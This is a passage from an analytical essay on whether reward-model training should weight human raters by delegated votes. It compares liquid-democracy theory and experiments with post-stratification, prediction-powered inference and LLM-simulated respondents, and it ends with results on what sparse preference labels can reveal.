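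The crossover comes later when the population is more closely divided, because a single rater who is unusually close to the majority is then worth a great many ordinary ones. If the rates run from 0 to 0.9, so that 55 per cent of people support the typical majority answer, delegation stays ahead until there are nearly 1,000 raters.

The model assumes that every rater answers every question, so its number of raters corresponds to the number of raters per item in reward-model training. In the datasets described earlier, that number ranges from one to about 25, which is below the crossover in both examples. On these figures, the concentration of votes is a stronger argument against delegation in large, well-staffed rating projects than in small ones.

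### What happened with real ballots

Unlike in the model, a real person's answer to one question often helps predict their answer to another, so Cohensius and colleagues tested delegation on three kinds of real preference data. The first was approval ballots from several regions in the 2002 French presidential election, where each of the 16 candidates counted as a yes/no question. The second was people's rankings of sushi types, which the researchers turned into 45 pairwise questions of the form "is this one better than that one?" The third was rankings of university courses, which gave 36 such questions. The sushi and course questions closely resemble preference labels.

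For each number of raters, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of people to act as raters and let everyone else delegate to the nearest rater. In the sushi and course data, they also drew 15 questions at random each time. They then compared the weighted and unweighted majorities with the majority of the whole population.

Raters who agreed more with the majority received more votes, and the best received far more than the rest, but several good raters shared the weight, so no single rater dominated. The least conventional raters did not attract a block of followers either. Cohensius and colleagues' explanation is that people who often disagree with the majority do so on different questions, so they have little in common. The small number of questions probably also helped keep one rater from dominating, since 15 or 16 answers are too few to identify the most conventional rater reliably.

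Delegation gave a lower loss than equal votes in every dataset, except in very small French samples. Its advantage grew quickly with the number of raters. This is the opposite of the theoretical pattern, in which delegation helps small groups and harms large ones.

The exception is a problem for supporters of delegation, because delegation is supposed to help when there are very few raters. A likely cause is that one of only two or three raters can easily hold more than half the votes. That rater's opinions then decide the result for all 16 candidates, and the others cannot correct them. The sushi and course data show no such loss, so it is hard to predict whether delegation would do harm on a new set of questions.

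These tests also gave delegation a considerable advantage, because the followers' own answers to the questions under vote determined who their proxies were. The followers had all filled in complete ballots, which could have been counted directly instead.

### The critique from liquid democracy

The best-known criticism of delegation is about liquid democracy, where delegates can pass votes on and long chains of delegation may end with the same person. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the German Pirate Party, which adopted such a system in 2010. A linguistics professor collected so many delegations that, according to *Der Spiegel*, his vote was "like a decree".

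Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia asked whether this kind of concentration makes groups less accurate. In their model, as Berinsky and colleagues describe it, people vote on a single question that has a right answer. Each voter has a competence, meaning their chance of voting correctly, and votes are independent. People delegate only to someone more competent than themselves, an assumption that seems as favourable to delegation as possible.

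Delegation can make a group less accurate even when everyone delegates to a better judge. Suppose 1,001 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right. If they all vote, the majority is almost certain to be right, because so many independent errors nearly cancel. If they all delegate to the same person, who has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the group's chance of being right falls from nearly 100 per cent to 70.

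Kahng and colleagues prove that this danger is unavoidable for "local" rules, a large class in which each person's decision to delegate depends only on the people they know. A good rule should be more accurate than direct voting in at least some cases, and in large groups it should never be noticeably less accurate. No local rule meets both requirements, basically because a voter can see that a friend is better informed but cannot see how many other people will choose the same friend. Caragiannis and Micha strengthen the result by constructing cases in which local rules do much worse than either direct voting or giving one person all the power.

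Nearest-proxy delegation has no chains, so votes cannot pile up in quite this way. It is also less local than the rules in the theorem, because a developer who assigns all the proxies can see every weight. But the arithmetic of the 1,001 voters applies with or without chains, whenever many people independently have some information and a rule discards most of it.

### Limits on weight and the conditions for safety

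One reply is to limit how many votes any proxy can hold. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) describes two versions. Kahng and colleagues themselves proved that delegation meets both of their requirements if a central planner keeps every voter's weight below a limit that grows more slowly than √(ln N), where N is the number of voters. This limit is very tight, since √(ln N) is about 2.6 for a thousand voters and 3.7 for a million. Gölz and colleagues proposed a more flexible version, in which each person names several acceptable delegates and the planner picks one of them for each person to minimize the largest weight.

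Another reply is that extreme concentration is unlikely if people delegate in realistic ways. Berinsky and colleagues (2025) drop the social network and let anyone delegate to anyone else with some probability. They prove that delegation is safe in large groups if the largest weight grows more slowly than the number of voters and delegation raises average competence by some fixed amount.

They then show that three patterns of behaviour satisfy both conditions. In the first, people delegate with a fixed probability and choose at random among those more competent than themselves. In the second, less competent people delegate more often, but everyone who delegates chooses entirely at random. In the third, people delegate with a fixed probability and favour more competent delegates but don't always choose them. In the second and third patterns, the largest weight is very likely to grow no faster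 than the logarithm of the number of voters.

These assurances apply poorly to reward-model training, because they assume that a large share of the population votes. If 1,000 raters stand in for a million people, each carries an average of 1,000 votes however a developer assigns them. The critique also applies poorly, because it compares delegation with a vote by everyone, which is not available when most people supply no labels. The realistic alternative is to give the 1,000 raters equal votes, so delegation should be judged by how unequal it makes their weights. A developer could even out the weights by borrowing an idea from Gölz and colleagues and assigning each follower to whichever of several similar raters has the fewest votes so far.

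But spreading the weight is not always enough. In *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026) study voters who make the same mistakes. In their model, people delegate before a public signal, such as an audit or a piece of misinformation, makes some voters more reliable and others less so. The remaining voters then vote.

Suppose a report is equally likely to be accurate or misleading. Ordinary voters are right 60 per cent of the time in either case. Specialists are right 95 per cent of the time after an accurate report but only 40 per cent after a misleading one, which averages 67.5 per cent. A tenth of a large group are specialists, and everyone else delegates to them in equal numbers because their average is better. Each specialist then carries only ten votes, but the group will nearly always be wrong after a misleading report, so it will be right only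 about half the time overall. If everyone had voted directly, the group would nearly always have been right.

Gilbert and colleagues prove that delegating by average competence can cause this kind of harm, and that a beneficial rule may even send votes to people with lower average competence. Their most cautious remedy allows a voter to delegate only to someone who is better by a set margin whatever the signal is. This protects accuracy, but few delegations may qualify if different people are reliable in different circumstances.

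### Experiments with people

Experiments disagree on whether people concentrate votes too much. *Liquid Democracy in Practice* (Revel, Halpern and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments with 101 participants in total. The groups had 11 to 32 members and included a sports team, a research group and university classes. Participants were given five tasks, such as recognising landmarks or predicting sports results. For each task, they either answered the questions themselves or named another member to answer for them. They later answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare delegation with direct voting by the same people.

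Delegation raised the share of correct answers in all six groups, by 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The average across the groups rose from 70.0 to 72.0 per cent. The groups were too small for these gains to be statistically significant. Only about 1 per cent of delegates received five or more votes besides their own.

These percentages measure the average accuracy of the votes, weighted by the number of people behind each vote, not how often the group reached the right decision. In the example of the 1,001 voters, delegation raises average accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent but makes the group's decision much less reliable.

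Berinsky and colleagues report a larger set of six experiments, with 168 participants in groups of 14 to 50. People delegated a little under half the time. Those who knew less delegated more often, and more knowledgeable people were more likely to receive votes, as the theory of safe delegation requires. The researchers found no sign of harmful concentration in 31 of the 32 cases they examined, although one participant received more than half the votes in one experiment.

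*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022; revised June 2026) reaches a more negative conclusion, though it begins with a theorem in favour of delegation. The theorem applies to a group of any finite size that shares a goal and includes known experts and at least two non-experts, some of whom may know almost nothing. If people use delegation well, the group is more likely to be right than if everyone votes.

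Delegation works best when few raters use it. In a group of five with one expert, the expert is right 70 per cent of the time and the others have accuracies spread evenly between 50 and 70 per cent. If everyone votes, the group is right 71.7 per cent of the time. If only non-experts with accuracies below about 54 per cent delegate to the expert, which is roughly one in five of them, this rises to 73.1 per cent. If all the non-experts delegate, it falls to the expert's 70 per cent. The possible gain is therefore small, and too much delegation leaves the group less accurate than if everyone had voted.

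Three hundred people played this game online, in groups of five with one expert or groups of fifteen with three. Some sessions allowed delegation, some allowed abstention and some included both. Participants delegated between two and three-and-a-half times as often as they should have. The raw differences in group accuracy were too small to be significant, so Mooers and colleagues used the recorded choices to simulate each experiment 100,000 times. They then compared the voting rules on decisions where the rules disagreed. Voting by everyone was right more often than delegation in 70 per cent of the simulated experiments with groups of five and 67 per cent with groups of fifteen.

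The second experiment had 550 participants, who learned their own scores in a training stage but were given no figures for the experts' accuracy. They watched a cloud of moving dots for one second and judged whether some of the dots were drifting left or right. Each delegated vote went to someone chosen at random from the top fifth on recent trials. In the simulations, voting by everyone again did better than delegation, in 87 per cent of cases with groups of 5, 97 per cent with groups of 15 and 95 per cent with a group of 125.

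In both experiments, groups did better when poorly informed people abstained than when they delegated their votes to a few experts. With abstention, groups did about as well as when everyone voted, and slightly better in the first experiment. This is relevant to raters because those who supply no labels are in effect abstaining, which leaves the remaining votes equal.

Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from their designs. Revel and colleagues and Berinsky and colleagues let people choose among acquaintances, so the votes spread out. Mooers and colleagues allowed only a fifth of each group to receive votes, so votes were likely to concentrate once many people delegated. Nearest-proxy delegation with few raters is closer to the Mooers design, since a small number of people must receive all the votes. But it gives each follower's vote to the most similar rater, while participants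 in all three studies were looking for someone who knew more.

### Guesses at a fact or statements of preference

All of these experiments and the theorems on liquid democracy concern questions with right answers. Berinsky and colleagues acknowledge that some decisions depend on subjective criteria that their model leaves out. Revel and colleagues warn that conflicts between moral values may not depend on factual evidence. Much of the dispute over delegation depends on whether a question has a right answer, because a follower contributes something different in each case.

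When votes are guesses at a fact, a follower who delegates adds no evidence, because a hundred copies of one rater's guess are still one guess. The best weight for a rater therefore depends on accuracy, not on the number of followers. For independent voters whose accuracy p is known, the ideal weight is ln(p/(1−p)), so a rater who is right 70 per cent of the time should get about twice the weight of one who is right 60 per cent of the time. Weighting raters by their followers helps only if people tend to follow accurate raters, and even then it can easily give popular raters too much weight.

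When votes state what people want, followers' preferences are part of what is being measured, so each follower who agrees with a rater is another reason to choose what that rater wants. Suppose 60 per cent of a population would answer every question in a set one way and 40 per cent would answer the other way. With three random raters and equal votes, the minority wins if it supplies two or three of the raters, which has a probability of 35 per cent. With delegation, it wins only if it supplies all three, which has a probability of 6 per cent. A single rater may carry 60 per cent of the votes in this example, which is not a defect, because 60 per cent of the people agree with that rater on every question.

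*Information aggregation with delegation of votes* (2023) evaluates liquid democracy by how likely it is to choose the option that matches the facts and how likely it is to choose the option that is best for the voters' welfare. A rule can do well on one standard and badly on the other, so an experiment on landmarks or moving dots cannot settle whether delegation represents people's wishes.

Some supporters of delegation go further and treat the absence of a right answer as a complete defence. *Incentivising Participation in Liquid Democracy with Breadth-First Delegation* (2018) sets aside the impossibility result of Kahng and colleagues partly because its own model has no ground truth. That is a fair reply to the theorem, but concentrated weight can distort preferences too. In the yes/no model of Cohensius and colleagues, the majority's answer can represent either the truth or what most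 people want. If a follower disagrees with the majority at a rate of 0.3 and their proxy at a rate of 0.1, the proxy votes against the follower's wishes on 34 per cent of questions. The proxy's unusual opinions affect all of its followers' votes at once, so the errors do not cancel as they would among many raters with equal votes.

Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2020), in *Representative Committees of Peers*, prove a result about preferences that favours equal votes. They measure disagreement by how often a set of decisions goes against what each person wants. If a randomly chosen committee of n people decides with equal votes, the expected disagreement exceeds the lowest possible by a fraction of order 1/√n at most, whatever the population's opinions and however many questions there are. Weighting members by their number of followers can improve on this when there are few questions,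 but when there are many, equal votes give the best worst-case guarantee within a broad family of rules that use information about how close people's opinions are.

Reward-model training involves many questions, so this result counts against delegation. But it describes a worst-case population, and the sushi and course data suggest that real preferences are less extreme. Whether delegation works depends on how far opinions cluster. A similar proxy is a good substitute on nearly every question if people fall into camps that agree on most things, as in the 60–40 example. But if each person departs from the majority in their own way, no proxy is a good substitute for anyone, and followers tend to delegate to whoever is most conventional.

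Preference labels contain both kinds of vote. When raters compare two pieces of code, they are mostly guessing which one works, and a developer would do better to weight them equally or by accuracy than by how many people they resemble. When they compare a religious and a secular reply to a grieving person, they are mostly saying which they would want to read, so the number of people who share their view is relevant. Using the same follower weights for every prompt would therefore be wrong for one kind or the other. Developers would first have to sort the prompts, and they could not do this by measuring how much raters disagree, because disagreement can come from difficult facts as easily as from different values.

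## The statistical alternative: estimating the absent raters' answers directly

Under delegation, when a follower chooses a proxy, the proxy gets another vote and the developer learns roughly where the follower stands. Statisticians would instead use that information to estimate the follower's answers directly.

Most of delegation's advantage comes from the information followers provide. With five raters drawn at random from an evenly spread population, the midpoint estimate that Cohensius and colleagues recommend when only the votes are known has a loss of 0.048. The delegated mean, which also uses information from the followers, has a loss of 0.013.

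The developer can get more from the same information without delegation. Suppose the four raters stand at 1, 3, 6 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, but 70 per cent of people are spread evenly over the lower half and 30 per cent over the upper half. When followers name their nearest rater, the developer learns that 28 per cent of people stand below 2, 35 per cent between 2 and 4.5, 16 per cent between 4.5 and 6.5, and 21 per cent above 6.5. Delegation treats everyone in an interval as if they held exactly the same position as its rater. A statistician might instead assume that people are spread evenly across each interval.

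| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population (the target) | 4.00 | 3.57 |
| Equal votes | 4.25 | 3 |
| Delegation | 3.76 | 3 |
| Even spread within each stretch | 4.03 | 3.57 |

The last method gives no rater any votes and uses the raters' positions only to mark out the scale, so that followers can say where they stand. Its weakness is the assumption about each stretch. In the tightly bunched population described earlier, with raters at 2 and 9 and a target of 5, it gives a mean of 3.0, which is closer to the target than delegation's 2.35 but much farther from it than the 5.5 that equal votes give.

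### Delegation as a way of filling in missing answers

Survey statisticians know nearest-proxy delegation as nearest-neighbour imputation. When someone leaves a question blank, the statistician copies the answer of the most similar person who answered it. In reward-model training, nearly everyone has left every question blank. If a developer fills in each follower's answers from the nearest rater and then takes the mean or majority, the result is exactly the same as with delegation, because each rater's answer is counted once for the rater and once for every follower.

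Delegation is one of many ways to predict an absent rater's answers, and copying a single person is often not the most accurate. For the follower in the earlier example, who disagrees with the majority on 30 per cent of questions, copying the proxy gets 34 per cent of answers wrong. Always predicting the majority's answer gets 30 per cent wrong, because it leaves out the proxy's own unusual opinions. Predicting the majority's answer requires enough raters to show what the majority thinks.

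However, if the developer records the majority's answer for every such follower, a population that splits 70 to 30 will look unanimous. It is better to record a probability, counting each follower as 0.7 of a vote for one answer and 0.3 for the other. In a reward model, a 70–30 split gives a score gap of about 0.85, while a unanimous vote pushes the gap up without limit.

### Matching the raters to the population

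In post-stratification, the developer divides the raters into groups, looks up each group's share of the population, and weights the raters so that the groups count in those proportions. This requires no information about any particular absent person.

Suppose 100 people rate answers for the college-admissions assistant, 80 from high-income families and 20 from low-income ones, while the population is split evenly between the two groups. An answer that mentions Pell Grants is supported by 20 per cent of the high-income raters and 90 per cent of the low-income raters. With equal votes, it has 16 + 18 = 34 supporters out of 100, and the fitted score gap is −0.66. To match the population, each high-income rater gets a weight of 50/80 = 0.625 and each low-income rater gets 50/20 = 2.5. The answer's support becomes 0.625 × 16 + 2.5 × 18 = 55 per cent and the gap becomes +0.20, so the reward model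 now gives a higher score to the answer that mentions the grants.

Post-stratification makes votes unequal too, since each low-income rater counts four times as much as a high-income one. But 20 people share the extra weight, so their quirks partly cancel out.

The method assumes that low-income raters resemble the low-income people who don't rate, and that the chosen groups capture the differences in opinion that matter. Demographic groups often capture little of those differences. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a language model given only people's demographic details matched 60.4 per cent of their answers to the US General Social Survey, while guessing the most common answer every time matched 59.3 per cent. Reweighting can still make a large difference when a group with distinctive views is nearly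 missing from the pool, as in the example.

Reweighting also requires the developer to choose which population the raters should represent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of RLHF, treats this choice as the central challenge and warns that ignoring differences between raters can bias the scores.

### Modelling each rater

Another approach is to model each rater and then decide whose predicted answers to count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) does this for judging whether online comments are toxic. Its model uses methods from film-recommendation systems to predict how each person in the dataset would label a comment that nobody has labelled. The developer then sets the jury's composition, for example six men and six women. The program repeatedly draws jurors who fit the description, predicts their ratings and combines the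 results.

The average error in predicting an individual's rating was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, 14 per cent of the classifications changed. Those juries reflected the moderators' ideas about who should decide, but a developer could instead fill the seats in proportion to the population.

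Jury learning predicts many answers from each rater's limited labels, which would help when each person has labelled only a few items. It doesn't show how someone who has labelled nothing would answer. For such a person, the model would have to rely on demographic details. *Venire* (2024), a later study of content moderation, reports that in Gordon and colleagues' own tests these details added little once the model had a rater's labels.

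### Correcting many predictions with a few labels

Any prediction model will make mistakes, and a large number of predictions can hide them. Prediction-powered inference measures the mistakes on people who have supplied real labels and subtracts them from the estimate. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces this idea to survey methods statisticians developed decades ago.

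Suppose a model predicts that 70 per cent of 10,000 absent people would choose the secular reply to the grieving user. For 200 raters, the model predicts 68 per cent, but only 58 per cent actually choose it. The model is 10 points too high on the raters, so the corrected estimate for the absent people is 60 per cent. In general,

estimate = λ × (average prediction for absent people) + average over raters of (actual answer − λ × predicted answer)

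Here λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. The example uses λ = 1, while λ = 0 ignores the predictions and returns the raters' plain average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the model is, and that a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise as the average of the human labels alone.

The gain depends on how well the predictions track differences between people. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between predictions and answers. A correlation of 0.2 saves only 4 per cent of the labels, while 0.6 saves 36 per cent.

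An ordinary reward model doesn't reduce the number of human ratings needed on a single pair of answers. *PEBS* (2026) trained one on the PRISM dataset, using labels from 1,113 people, and it correctly predicted 64 per cent of the choices of 278 others. But on any one pair the model predicts the same choice for everyone, so its predictions cannot correlate with differences in people's choices.

Results on real data have been modest. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), the correction made estimates of averages from an American health survey as precise as if the survey had 10 to 12 per cent more respondents. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested the correction on 5,360 human preference comparisons, using 100 to 500 human labels at a time. The standard method helped only marginally, because the language model's preferences correlated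 weakly with people's. A version that first learned which comparisons the model tends to get right did significantly better.

The guarantee also assumes that the raters are a random sample of the population. If the model's errors on volunteers differ from its errors on everyone else, that difference biases the corrected estimate. Delegation has an advantage here because followers' choices of proxies can partly compensate for a one-sided pool of raters.

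### Language models in place of absent people

Language models can predict answers for people who have never rated anything, from a description of them. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals, made by 267 volunteers during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They trained six models on the choices of half the volunteers, describing each person by characteristics such as age, education and political orientation. The best model correctly predicted 76.7 per cent of the other half's choices.

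They also tested whether predictions improve a small sample's estimate of how often each proposal wins its pairings, which is close to a Borda score. Win rates from a random 5 per cent of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining people raised this to about 75 per cent. With a 25 per cent sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. The results barely depended on which personal details the models received, so the predictions probably helped mostly by filling in comparisons that the 13 people had made too rarely, and less by showing how the absent people differed from them.

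In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) had language models vote for people who might abstain. The models' choices matched individual voters' 84.5 per cent of the time in American national elections, but only 5.7 per cent of the time in a participatory budget in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents chose among many projects. The collective results matched much better, at about 70 per cent under voting rules designed for proportional representation. This was partly due to the rules themselves, since under one of them 84 per cent of the winning projects stayed the same even when 80 per cent of voters were absent and nobody replaced them. A conventional machine-learning model predicted individual choices slightly better than the language models did.

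Richer information about each person helps in estimating their answers. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and gave them surveys. Simulations of these people then answered survey questions that the researchers had held back. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
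| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% |
| Decision trees using demographics and other survey answers | 72.6% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The decision trees, an ordinary statistical method, did as well as the language model. They had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same question, but a developer would also have this kind of data from raters' labels.

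In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results. They simulated individuals using more than 500 earlier answers from each person, then tested the simulations in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On a measure of closeness where a perfect match scores 1, the simulations scored 0.748. Simulations based only on demographic details scored 0.746, and the model with no personal information scored 0.734. Within each question, the correlation between simulated and real answers averaged 0.20. By the rule of thumb, a correlation of that size would save about 4 per cent of human labels.

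*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reached a correlation of 0.59 for 500 members of a German household panel, enough to save about a third. The panel covers topics such as work, family and household equipment, where one answer often implies another. Peng and colleagues used mostly unfamiliar material, and their simulations did worse on political questions and on questions asking for a positive or negative judgement. Preference labels are judgements of that kind, so their lower figure is probably the better guide.

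Another measure of these models is how many randomly chosen people would give an equally accurate result. Peng and colleagues put this number at about 10 for their simulations. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) finds 21 for GPT-6 Astra and 23 for Claude Fable 5.2 on older surveys. Using another population's real answer to the same question was worth 10 people. On an evenly split yes/no question, 23 random respondents give a typical error of about 10 percentage points. A simulation would therefore help a developer with five raters, but add little to several hundred who represent the population well. Simulating more people doesn't help. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) warns that too many synthetic answers produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value.

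Predictions are also less accurate for some groups. All six models in the Brazilian study predicted liberals better than conservatives and graduates better than people without a degree, even when the researchers balanced the training data. Peng and colleagues found lower accuracy for people with less education or lower incomes. The best model in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* was worth only 13 to 17 respondents on surveys of populations that are underrepresented online, including those in Africa and Latin America. These people are also likely to be missing from a pool of raters, so predictions are least accurate for the people whose answers developers most need to predict.

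More personal information can narrow these gaps. In Park and colleagues' study, the difference in accuracy between education groups fell from 6.9 percentage points with demographic details to 2.7 with interviews and surveys. But a developer who can interview absent people for two hours could ask them to rate answers instead.

### Choosing a proxy and being predicted

Supporters of delegation can reply that accuracy is not the only standard. A follower who chooses a proxy has agreed to the arrangement, can see who holds the vote and can take it back, whereas a model can predict someone's answers without that person knowing.

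Whether a predicted answer can replace a rater's vote depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes several roles that raters can play. If labels are evidence about what a community prefers, a developer should use whatever estimates those preferences best, and an accurate prediction is as good as a vote. But raters may also have authority, meaning that their choices bind the developer because of whom the raters represent. A prediction of those choices does not have that authority, just as an accurate opinion poll cannot replace an election.

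The argument from consent supports delegation only when followers choose their own proxies. If a developer calculates which raters are most similar and assigns votes accordingly, the followers have not consented, and the assignment is only a prediction that one person would answer like another. Majumdar and colleagues say that AI representation would be irrelevant or even unwelcome to people who abstain deliberately, and the same objection applies to assigned proxies. Coyne's account doesn't clearly favour delegation either. It bases raters' authority on random or representative selection and on the developer's agreement to be bound, so a randomly selected panel with equal votes could have authority without any followers.

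Prediction can also involve consent. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which an AI agent interviews a user, takes part in discussions when the user is away, and produces a result that the user can inspect and correct at any time. This gives users more control over individual decisions than a proxy they choose once. Under either method, withdrawing a vote does not change a model that has already been trained on it.

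### How much each method asks of absent people

Post-stratification needs the least information, since census totals are enough. Predictions from demographic details need a short description of each person, and the more accurate simulations need hundreds of answers or a long interview. Delegation falls in between, because a follower who chooses among five raters gives one answer but has to learn enough about the raters to choose well.

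The developer can use a random sample, rather than every follower, to estimate what share of the population is closest to each rater. But the people in that sample could label answers instead, so delegation has to make better use of their time than direct labelling.

Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen people each answer one question, and the developer has 100 prompts on which the population splits 60 to 40. If each person labels one prompt, every prompt gets ten labels, and the estimated share has a typical error of about 15 percentage points. If each person instead names the rater whose views are closest to their own, all 1,000 answers apply to every prompt. The typical error then falls to about 1.5 points if the population consists of two camps, the members of each camp agree with one another on everything, and each camp has at least one rater. But if people differ from the majority in separate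 ways, the weighted result mostly reflects the opinions of one rater who usually sides with the majority, and asking more people doesn't correct this.

A language model would need no input from these 1,000 people. If its predictions of preference labels were as informative as the answers of 23 random respondents, as the best model's were on older survey questions, it would do better than the ten direct labels per prompt but worse than delegation when raters fall into two clear camps. Delegation therefore makes the best use of a follower's single answer only if a rater who is close to the follower on some prompts stays close on the rest.

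## Whether sparse labels can show who should stand in for whom

A developer who passes each follower's vote to the nearest active rater has to know the follower's views. Followers have supplied no labels, so the developer has to infer their views from something like a short questionnaire or personal details. The theorems that favour delegation assume that every follower finds the right proxy, and this assumption is the first point on which the cases for and against delegation differ.

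Meir and colleagues observe in *Safe Voting* that delegation on a single yes/no comparison doesn't help a follower who knows their own answer. Suppose a follower prefers the secular reply to the grieving user. If some active rater prefers it too, delegating to that rater adds one vote for the secular reply, just as voting directly would. If every active rater prefers the religious reply, the follower's vote goes to that reply instead. The developer also has to ask for the follower's opinion to find the nearest rater, and could simply count that opinion as a vote.

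Delegation can therefore help only on questions the follower has not answered, and only if people who agree on some questions tend to agree on others. How much a developer can learn about these patterns of agreement depends on how many answers each person gives.

### What one answer per person reveals about a population

One yes/no answer per person cannot show how preferences are distributed, however many people take part. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* for a model in which each person gives every feature of a response a weight and scores the response by the weighted sum of its features. Choices between responses follow the Bradley–Terry model.

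Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights. If someone in the first half chooses answer A with probability p, someone in the second half chooses it with probability 1 − p, so overall A is always chosen half the time. The same is true if nobody cares and every weight is zero. A population split between devout and secular users thus produces the same anonymous yes/no labels as one that is indifferent to religion. Those labels still show the overall balance of opinion on each question. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds that some people may have no preference but have to pick an answer because the interface offers only two.

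A second answer from each person can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose everyone compares a religious and a secular reply on two prompts. Indifferent people choose at random, so about half of them choose the same kind of reply both times, while nearly everyone in the divided population does.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It represents each person as a direction in d-dimensional space, where a person prefers whichever answer lies further along their direction. A single comparison shows what share of people point into one half of the space. Adding equal numbers of people who point in exactly opposite directions brings every such share closer to 50 per cent but does not reveal which directions those are. Two comparisons per person also show which choices go together, and the paper proves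 that this is enough to recover the whole distribution of directions.

Their theorem assumes that preferences are linear in known features of the text, that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength, and that the developer can write a pair of answers that differ in any chosen direction. Estimating the distribution of preferences may also take an enormous number of people. For the kth moment (the average for k = 1, the spread for k = 2, finer detail after that) in d dimensions, their bound on the sample size grows roughly as d^(k/2) if each person answers k questions, but as (d+1)^(3k+2) if each answers only two. For the third moment in ten dimensions, the second expression is about 285 billion. These are upper limits, and a better method might need far fewer people.

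Chidambaram and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using an older theorem from econometrics. They show that one choice among three answers can identify the distribution, provided the answers people see are varied enough. Each such choice contains two comparisons by the same person, since the chosen answer beats both of the others. For example, if the three replies are religious, neutral and secular, with feature values of −1, 0 and 1, people with a weight of 3 or −3 choose the neutral reply about 5 per cent of the time, while indifferent people choose it a third of the time.

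### The welfare lost with one comparison each

Even the average benefit of an answer can be impossible to learn from one comparison per person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with each valuation multiplied by a number η that measures how reliably choices follow valuations. They prove that with one comparison each, every possible rule can do worse than the best answer by a factor of

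(η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

when there are many answers to choose from. For η = 5 the factor is about 2.5, so the rule may achieve only 40 per cent of the average value that was available.

In a numerical version of their construction, let η = 5, and suppose about 20 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80 per cent value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer, and the majority, whose preference is weaker, still chooses it 38 per cent of the time. Overall, the special answer wins exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. Its average value is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from them.

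This seems to contradict Ge and colleagues, who show that one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average value. The results differ because Ge and colleagues give everyone preferences of the same overall strength, while Gölz and colleagues allow a small group to care intensely and a large one hardly at all. Gölz and colleagues' assumption fits the college-admissions assistant better, because omitting Pell Grants greatly harms a few applicants and hardly affects the rest.

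Asking each person for more comparisons does not remove the loss by itself. A rule could use the connections between one person's comparisons, but Gölz and colleagues show that the same bound applies to any rule that rarely selects an answer that loses to every other answer. Those rules include Borda, and hence the idealised reward model. When η is large, Borda can lose a factor of about η, twice the minimum. If training must also keep the language model close to its earlier behaviour, the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with η. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to do at least as well as any rival in head-to-head comparisons, attains the lowest possible factor with or without this constraint.

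Delegation cannot reduce this loss. At best it reproduces the votes of the whole population, which in the example split evenly on every pair. The loss comes from using those votes as the target, because a yes/no vote does not record how much someone cares.

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) ask how many times each person would have to repeat the same comparison before a developer could rank options by average value. If the smallest difference in average value is Δ, the obvious method, which estimates each person's valuations and averages them, needs a number of repeats that grows as 1/Δ². Better methods need only about ln(1/Δ), and no method can improve on that rate. For Δ = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, the obvious method needs 10,000 repeats and the better ones need about five. The analysis treats repeats as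 independent, but someone who sees the same pair five times will probably remember what they chose. Real users rarely provide even that many repeats. Aiyer and Shao cite a dataset from the leaderboard LM Arena with 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three votes each.

### From a population to a person

Sparse labels can show how preferences are distributed across a group without showing where each person stands. Suppose 60 per cent of people belong to camp A and 40 per cent to camp B, and everyone gives their own camp's usual answer 80 per cent of the time. With two answers from each person in a large sample, a developer who knows that both camps are equally consistent can work out the 60–40 split. But 32 per cent of people give one answer typical of each camp, and the developer can only guess which camp they belong to. Assigning everyone to the more likely camp puts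 17 per cent of people in the wrong one.

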